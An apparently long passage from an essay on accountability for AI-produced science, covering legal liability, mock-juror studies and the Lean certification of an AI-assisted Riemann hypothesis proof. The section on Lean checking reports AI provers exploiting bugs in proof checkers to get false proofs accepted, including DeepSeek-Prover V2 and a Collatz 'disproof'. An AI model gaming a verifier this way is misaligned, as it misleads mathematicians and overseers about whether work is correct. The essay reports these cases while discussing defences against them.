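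So accepting the machine's advice can protect whoever accepts it, at least if the advice is conventional. The doctors who were judged most harshly had rejected the machine's advice and departed from normal practice. When the machine recommended something unusual, the 2023 participants judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. The protection also seems to be shrinking in the United States, where the gap in ratings between accepting and rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7.

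This is weak evidence against Elish's argument, because participants rated only the doctor and weren't asked to divide the blame between her, the hospital and the software company. They could have thought her fairly reasonable and still blamed her more than anyone else. The chemist is also less protected than these doctors. Her claim is new, so she can't appeal to standard practice, and her system, unlike the one in the story, has no regulator's approval.

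Overruling a machine that turns out to be right is riskier. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 participants considered malpractice cases against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. They blamed him more if an AI system had found it. According to the medical podcast Code & Cure, it helped him little if the AI had missed it too. But Xi and Shroff (2025) report in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that participants were more lenient if they learned how accurate the AI was. The chemist may protect herself as well as her readers by publishing the system's accuracy record.

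Mock jurors also care how the radiologist worked. In a 2026 follow-up, they judged a case in which an AI system flagged a possible brain bleed and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was none. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found him at fault if he had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if he had looked twice, even though the patient was no better off. AJMC (2026) points out that reading a scan twice might not help a radiologist when the AI itself missed something.

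A second look at a scan could at least have found the bleed. If the chemist read her derivation twice without following it, she might get some sympathy too, but the second reading wouldn't have made her claim any more reliable.

If people blame a signer more for overruling a machine that was right, she has a reason to sign whatever it produces, and if she does, readers learn nothing from her signature. This pressure is probably weaker in science than in medicine. A radiologist who wrongly overrules the machine leaves a patient with an untreated bleed, but when a chemist refuses to sign a true claim, usually no one knows they have lost anything.

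Scientists can also lose people's trust by relying on AI even when nothing has gone wrong. *When disclosure rules are not enough* describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway (2023) in which 402 US laypeople judged researchers for delegating parts of their work to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants rated using the model as less morally acceptable, expected less accurate work from it, and were less willing to trust the researcher with future projects. Nobody told them whether the researcher had checked the output, so they may have assumed that a student's work gets more scrutiny. Other scientists might judge differently, and so might laypeople now that AI systems are more capable and more familiar. But if the result still holds, the chemist has a reason not to mention the system, even though it is what her readers most need to know about.

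### What legal liability is for

These participants were all judging conduct, which is only part of what a court does. Legal liability can compensate people for losses, deter others from causing them, and give victims someone who has to respond to them. Does the liable person need to understand the claim for liability to do each of these things?

Compensation requires only money, so an insurer can cover staff wages at a laboratory that lost a year to a false claim even if nobody at the insurer knows any chemistry.

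Deterrence requires that the liable person can do something about the risk. The chemist can choose a better system, study its failures, or decline to sign. The company can retrain the system, test it on harder problems, or stop it from answering questions of a kind it often gets wrong. Neither has to follow the derivation to do these things, although somebody has to be able to find out that the claim was false. (Professional sanctions, such as taking away an engineer's licence, also deter, but they pay the victims nothing.)

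Victims often want more than money. A court can make a company hand over its records and answer questions, which a letter from the other laboratory might not achieve. But a court cannot order anyone to understand the derivation, and explaining why the claim was false is the one function of liability that requires this understanding.

Doctors disagree about who should be liable when AI causes harm. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of European radiologists in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. A psychiatrist quoted in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected the blame to fall on the doctor, who is "still supposed to be overseeing it".

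### Making someone pay without fault or understanding

The law already makes people pay for things they did not understand and could not have prevented. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. For example, a hospital pays if a surgeon it employs is negligent, even though its managers can't perform surgery themselves.

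The best defence of these rules is that they put the cost on someone who can reduce the risk or insure against it. A hospital can choose its surgeons carefully, supervise them and buy insurance, while a patient can do very little. Strict liability also helps victims when nobody understands what went wrong. To prove negligence, a victim has to show that someone was careless, which may be impossible if no one can explain how the system reached its conclusion. Under strict liability she has to show only that the product was defective and caused her loss.

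Suppose again that a company releases 500 results, 150 of them false, and that one false result in ten costs another laboratory £50,000. The total loss is 15 × £50,000 = £750,000, or £1,500 per result. If a different scientist signs each result and is liable for it, she has a 3% chance of owing £50,000. She can do little about this except refuse to sign, and she may not have the money. If the company is liable, it can expect to pay about £750,000 and can budget for it. It also has a reason to spend £200,000 on a test that catches half of the false results before release, because the test would save it £375,000. The same test would save each scientist only £750 on average, so none of them would pay £200,000 for it.

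This defence works only if liability falls on somebody who can reduce the risk or insure against it. A chemist who can do neither is much like the operators at Three Mile Island, and making her liable mostly protects the company. This is true even if she volunteers, because promising to pay gives her neither the money nor any control over the system.

She might be able to buy insurance, though. An insurer would want to examine the system's failures before setting a premium, and if it asked for much more than £1,500, she would learn that someone with money at stake doubts the record. But insurers do best when losses are independent. If one flaw in the system causes a hundred false results, all the claims may arrive in the same year.

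Vicarious liability doesn't suit the system's own mistakes, because an employer usually pays only when an employee has done something wrong. A university could be liable if its chemist hid the system's record, but perhaps not if she disclosed the record and the system happened to be wrong. The system itself isn't an employee, and it is hard to say what negligence would mean for a system. Holding its developer strictly liable avoids both problems, because strict liability doesn't depend on employment or negligence.

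Liability could also go too far, since few people would publish a conjecture if they had to pay for everyone's failed attempts to build on it. A sensible rule would cover only results that a company presents as established. The company could still publish the rest as conjectures with the system's record attached, and other laboratories could decide whether to risk building on them.

Without such a rule, who pays may depend on the terms of use. If those terms make users responsible for everything they publish, the chemist carries a risk that the company is much better able to reduce. She is unlikely to get the terms changed on her own, but her university could refuse to buy the system until the company agrees to share the cost.

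## Certifying mathematical proofs that no human has read

The chemist has no program to check whether the ninth step of her derivation is valid, but mathematicians can check a proof with a program if somebody writes it in a formal language. In November 2026, they used several such programs to certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody had read the proof, and its author admitted that he had not mastered all the mathematics around it.

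### Earlier proofs that depended on computers

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries and had a computer check them, which took more than a thousand hours, according to the magazine Asterisk.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could survey this proof, meaning go through it and see that it worked. Anyone who believed the theorem was relying partly on evidence that a machine had run properly, as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a brilliant colleague called Simon, who stops giving proofs and just reports that he has verified his results. The others admire him so much that they accept "Simon says" in place of a proof. Mathematicians had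 better grounds for trusting a computer, but those grounds concerned the machine's reliability rather than the mathematics of maps.

Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. The conjecture is that no packing of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. After years of work, the journal's referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the calculations. Hales then led a project to write out the whole proof for a proof checker, and the project finished in 2014.

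A person still had to decide whether the formal version meant the right thing. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe a detail that Scharf noticed in 2017. Hales had shown that the density of a packing inside a ball of radius *r* is at most

π/√18 + *c*/*r*,

where *c* could be different for each packing. The intended theorem used one *c* for all of them. For any single packing, *c*/*r* still shrinks to nothing as the ball grows, so the 74% limit survives. But the theorem was weaker than intended, and the checker had no way to notice.

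### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. It breaks each proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and what came before. The check is the same whether a professor, a student or an AI system wrote the proof.

Proofs in Lean normally use three axioms. Roughly, they let an author treat two statements that imply each other as equal, pick an element from any nonempty collection, and count things as equal after grouping them as equivalent. But an author can add others, and anyone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line. Lean therefore has a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on. The list also shows "sorry", a placeholder for parts the author hasn't proved yet.

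A proof can pass all this and still prove the wrong thing. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that it is easy to write a complicated statement unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis, name it TheRiemannHypothesis, and prove it.

Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit flaws in the software. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted may learn to exploit a bug even if nobody intends it to. Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, started a discussion in December 2025 in which one participant recalled that some published proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover V2 were false because they had used a bug in an old version of Lean. Listing the axioms those proofs relied on would have exposed them.

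The manual recommends a stricter procedure for such proofs. Somebody trustworthy writes the theorem in a separate file. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in a sealed-off part of the computer, exports it as plain data, and rechecks it with one or more checkers. The tool also confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file.

### Seventeen million lines and four criteria

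The Riemann zeta function ζ(*s*) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and it can be extended in a standard way to every other complex number except 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that ζ(*s*) is zero only when *s* is −2, −4, −6 and so on, or has real part 1/2. The hypothesis matters because the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out.

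On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. It consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint (2026), he wrote that Claude had "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". RMF24's *Czy AI pomogła rozwiązać jedną z największych zagadek matematyki?* reports that he released no readable version because he thought publishing a huge mass of mathematical gibberish would be an obvious mistake. Both outlets also reported that the work ran to over 250,000 pages, but that figure was a joke, and Alpöge apologised for it.

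The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). In it, they "hereby certify that both the statement and the proof" are correct. They applied four criteria.

1. The formal statement is the right one. People judged this. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had gone over it.
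2. The code compiles. Programs settled this, although dozens of people ran them, on their own machines, and got the same raw proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. Members of the community wrote a short file that contains only the Riemann hypothesis and uses only Mathlib's definitions. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

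The human part was small, since in Mathlib the Riemann hypothesis amounts to a single sentence: for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one. Someone who knows both number theory and Lean can see that this is harmless, but a suspicious reader might take the condition for a loophole.

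The reader would also have to check the definition of ζ. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work behind it, and a journal of formalised mathematics accepted the article in June 2025. Loeffler and Stoll used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions, so a serious mistake in it would probably have shown up. The statement existed long before Alpöge's proof, so neither he nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

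Any strange definitions in the 17 million lines don't affect whether the theorem is true, as long as its final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and every step of the proof is valid.

### Ways the certificate could still be wrong

According to the Lean manual, a careful user of comparator still has to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator works properly and its sandbox is secure, that no bug affects every checker, and that the theorem is stated correctly.

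Proof checkers can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that Lean's kernel accepted it, as did Nanoda, an independent checker. But the disproof was wrong, because it exploited a bug in the kernel. The developers released a fix one hour after receiving a bug report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

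Two checkers failed because they had different bugs. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that Nanoda didn't share the kernel's bug, but that one proof can exploit unrelated bugs in both. This limits how much reassurance a second checker provides. If an innocent mistake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past each of three checkers, and their bugs are unrelated, it has a 1 in a billion chance of getting past all three. That calculation doesn't apply when someone is looking for proofs that all three will accept.

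The November certificate was better protected. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. The checks also ran on exported data, so malicious code in Alpöge's files couldn't affect them. The main remaining risk is an error in the compilers or hardware, or in those two correctness proofs, that coincides with errors in all the other checkers. Someone could also have overlooked a problem with the statement. The remaining doubt is hard to quantify, but it is surely smaller than the 1% doubt that Hales's referees still had.

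An undetected bug would also undermine the Riemann hypothesis less than it would undermine the proof. Most mathematicians already believed or suspected that the hypothesis was true, so if the proof failed, they would probably go back to believing it on the earlier evidence.

The certificate in the joint statement is also limited to the classical hypothesis. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Alpöge's argument also covers a generalised version, for a family of functions related to ζ.

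### Mathematicians and the Clay Institute respond

As of December 2026, no journal had published a complete human-readable account of the proof. Early reviewers said a core idea was to carry over to the whole numbers some methods developed for the Weil conjectures, a set of results about equations over finite number systems.

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was "super excited" about the solution, according to International Business Times, but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that an AI system had produced it. He also pointed out that nobody yet understands the whole proof. James McKee of Royal Holloway found the pace at which AI was automating proofs both disturbing and exciting. Kit Yates, a mathematical biologist, argued in Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* that journals should make authors explain what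 is new in a result, why it matters and what AI contributed.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but said the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, whose rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". According to the Greek website Gazzetta, the rules require proper publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by experts. Experts would still have to accept a proof that a proof checker has certified, though the certificate may lead them to do so sooner.

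On the day of Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians also heard about a rival proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft without AI, and others were still working through it, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Masullo can presumably explain his argument to a critic, but nobody yet knows whether it is right. Alpöge's proof is harder to explain because no human has read it, but it gives better evidence about whether the hypothesis is true.

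Human endorsement alone has a poor record of certifying proofs. In *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*, Fabricius (2021) told Lean users that an Indian expert committee had spent over a year reviewing Eswaran's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and found it correct. Patrick Massot replied that the proof contained an error people had known about for years.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-authored manuscripts claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Several researchers told *Science* they couldn't follow the papers. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, report that Lean code had verified 162 of the manuscripts, and that OpenAI soon withdrew or revised several because of errors. For the other 560, more than three-quarters of the total, a reader without the time or expertise to check the proofs can rely only on OpenAI's word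 and reputation.

Even the formally checked results are harder to judge than the Riemann proof. Kallel and El Louadi examined ten results that OpenAI had published in August with complete Lean proofs, three standard axioms and support for independent checking. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, so a person had to read only one part in 380. But the statements contained 218 definitions that OpenAI had supplied itself rather than taken from Mathlib. OpenAI recorded the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI system had done the review.

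One of the ten was a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns von Neumann algebras, a kind of infinite-dimensional algebraic structure. Its statement was 223 lines long and had 22 new definitions. Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that the example lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, which looked machine-generated, and others found an apparent mistake in it. Some people asked language models which side was right. After four weeks, Kallel and El Louadi could find no record of a qualified specialist reading the statement and reporting what it meant.

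Kallel and El Louadi take no side on the mathematics. They suggest the dispute is about whether OpenAI's lemmas apply to the groups it constructed. This is puzzling, because a kernel wouldn't accept a lemma applied where its conditions fail. If the required property has its standard definition in the code, as they report, then a real error would have to be in another definition or in the checker.

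Another of the August results was a construction of a non-sofic group. This was presumably the work Scientific American had asked about when OpenAI's spokesperson said the company took responsibility for its correctness. The theorem's statement needs only three new definitions and fits in about a kilobyte, so an expert could read it in a morning. OpenAI therefore had solid grounds for taking responsibility in that case, but it would have much weaker grounds for doing so with an unchecked manuscript from October.

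Anthropic had handled an earlier result differently. In August 2026 Claude produced a new result about the zeta function. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the work to understand it while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version. Readers of that result had two people who could discuss the argument as well as a program that had checked it, while in November they had the program and an author who could discuss part of the argument.

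### Specification, regress and utility

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes believable because mathematicians read, criticise, teach and use it. In their new paper, DeMillo and Lipton call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution" and make three objections to machine-checked proofs in general.

The objection about specification is that a program can't check whether the definitions are right. The example given is Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid. It holds for a cube, where 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they worked out which solids the formula should cover.

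Kallel and El Louadi give a reason why better software will not remove this problem. Checking mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question would require a formal version of the question, and however many such checks were added, a person would still have to judge whether the last version was faithful. That judgment is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which can be stated in one sentence using standard terms that experts had settled beforehand. It is much harder for Connes's conjecture, where the person must judge 22 unfamiliar definitions, and DeMillo and Lipton's objection is strong in that case.

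They also object that checking leads to a regress, because somebody has to check the checker. The kernel is software, and so are the compiler that built it and the operating system it runs on. They rightly cite the summer's bugs as proof that the danger is real, but they wrongly attribute Nanoda's failure to blind spots it shared with Lean. They also say that a mathematician has to trust the AI model. But nobody needs to trust Claude to accept Alpöge's proof, just as nobody needs to trust a stranger who gives them the factors of a large number, because they can multiply the factors to check them.

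The rest of the regress is real, but it also applies to human readers, who get tired, skip steps and defer to one another. If we had to check every link before believing anything, we would have to reject almost all published mathematics. Checkers at least have different weaknesses from human readers. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote a 126,367-line formal proof of a published theorem in quantum complexity theory. The agents found and repaired two conditions in the theorem's statement and several errors in its intermediate estimates. This also counts against DeMillo and Lipton's prediction that formal provers will go on reporting failure without anyone learning how to fix the problem.

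Finally, they doubt that an unreadable proof is useful. In their view, people learn from it only whether the result has been verified, while a good proof gives them ideas they can use elsewhere.

That single bit can be very useful. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by less than √*x* ln(*x*)/(8π) whenever *x* is at least 2,657. There are about 4.4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰, and under this bound the estimate is off by less than 10⁵¹. Until November, anyone who used the bound had to state that it depended on the Riemann hypothesis. They can now leave out that condition without having read any of the proof.

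But DeMillo and Lipton are right that mathematicians want more than this. They valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to contain new ideas, and the proof is so long and rough that most of them haven't yet been able to find out whether it does. That is a good reason to study the proof, but not to doubt the theorem.

### Who can answer for the proof

DeMillo and Lipton challenge anyone with an AI-generated theorem to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and to send somebody who can explain it, defend its definitions and take questions from the audience. If Alpöge accepted, he would answer some questions well and would have to pass others on.

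| Question from the floor | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | The Mathlib experts who wrote and reviewed it |
| Does the code prove that statement? | The certifiers, or anyone who repeats the checks |
| Could a bug have let a false proof through? | The makers of the checkers |
| Why did you choose this approach? | Alpöge |
| What does this lemma contribute? | Alpöge for some lemmas, perhaps nobody yet for others |
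| Why is the hypothesis true? | Nobody in full, so far |

Professional engineers have a similar arrangement, in which one engineer signs for the whole project and specialists seal their own parts. The difference is that nobody seals the part of the proof that no human has read.

If a critic claims that a step is invalid, Alpöge, unlike the chemist, can point to the checkers that accepted it and invite the critic to run them again. On Brandom's account of assertion, showing that a challenge fails is one way to meet it. Alpöge can do this for all 17 million lines, including those he doesn't understand, but he can't use the checkers to explain why a step was a good idea. He is answering for his reliance on the checkers, and his evidence for relying on them is far better than a record of 70 successes in 100.

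If the proof turned out to have exploited a bug, he would owe mathematicians a retraction and might be unable to repair the argument without Claude. The makers of the checkers would have to fix the bug, as they fixed one in July, and could explain it. They did not vouch for this theorem by writing the software, just as a maker of laboratory scales does not vouch for every experiment that uses them. However, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, also endorsed the joint statement. Its interest in Lean's reputation is a good reason for outsiders to have run checkers of their own.

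The certifiers took on the most definite responsibility. They wrote that they had "full confidence", gave their reasons and explained how to repeat the work. Their signature is informative because a broken proof would very probably have failed their tests, whereas the chemist would sign a claim whether it was true or false. They signed as "the Lean and Mathlib communities", which is a weakness because a reader with a complaint has no obvious individual to write to, but it is less serious because the certificate doesn't depend on anyone's word.

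Gowers criticised the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which 16 researchers drafted over eight months after a conference in Leiden in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. According to The Indian Express, the declaration says that authors should disclose their use of AI, credit the human work behind a result, and remain responsible for the correctness of what they publish. It also says that mathematical organisations should be ready to step in when somebody claims a major result by unconventional means.

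Alpöge was open about Claude's part, and he released the Lean code so that other people could check that the result was correct. Releasing the code seems to satisfy the demand about correctness better than a promise to have read everything carefully. Crediting the human work is harder for him, because he would have to know which ideas in the proof came from whom. The drafters also worry about mathematicians who announce results in blog posts and press releases without the information needed to evaluate them. A note on a personal website is also informal, but this one came with the whole proof.

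Gowers imagined a system whose solutions turn automatically into formal proofs, which would leave humans with nothing to be responsible for. The Riemann proof came close, but people still had to vouch for the formal statement, run the checks and decide which checkers to trust.

Smaller papers can state more exactly who is responsible for what. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) states that AI agents found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. Its author chose the questions, read the main text in full, reviewed the proofs in the appendices and checked the main definitions and statements in Lean. He also lists which results the code doesn't cover, so readers can tell what the Lean kernel has checked and what they would need to ask him about.

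### Why a laboratory has no such checker

The chemist could perhaps have her derivation checked in Lean, if somebody translated it. Lean's kernel could then confirm that her conclusion follows *if* the approximation in the ninth step is accurate to within 1%, but not that the approximation is that accurate for real molecules at 600°C. The philosopher James Fetzer made this point about computers in 1988, arguing that a proof can establish how formal objects relate to each other, but not whether a physical thing behaves like the formal object meant to represent it.

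A formal derivation would still help her. Her critic would no longer need to check the algebra, so they could list the assumptions and start measuring. But someone would still have to do the measuring, and her confidence in the claim could not exceed her confidence in the least certain assumption it needs.

Many scientific claims have no derivation to translate. The *Lancet* paper on hydroxychloroquine depended on whether certain patients existed and what had happened to them, and LaCour's paper depended on whether anybody had answered a survey. A program can test whether the published totals add up, but somebody has to contact the hospitals to find out whether the patients existed.

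Once the checkers have accepted a proof, mathematicians can ignore Claude's track record because they can test the proof itself. But until another laboratory tests the chemist's claim, she has little besides her system's record to judge it by.
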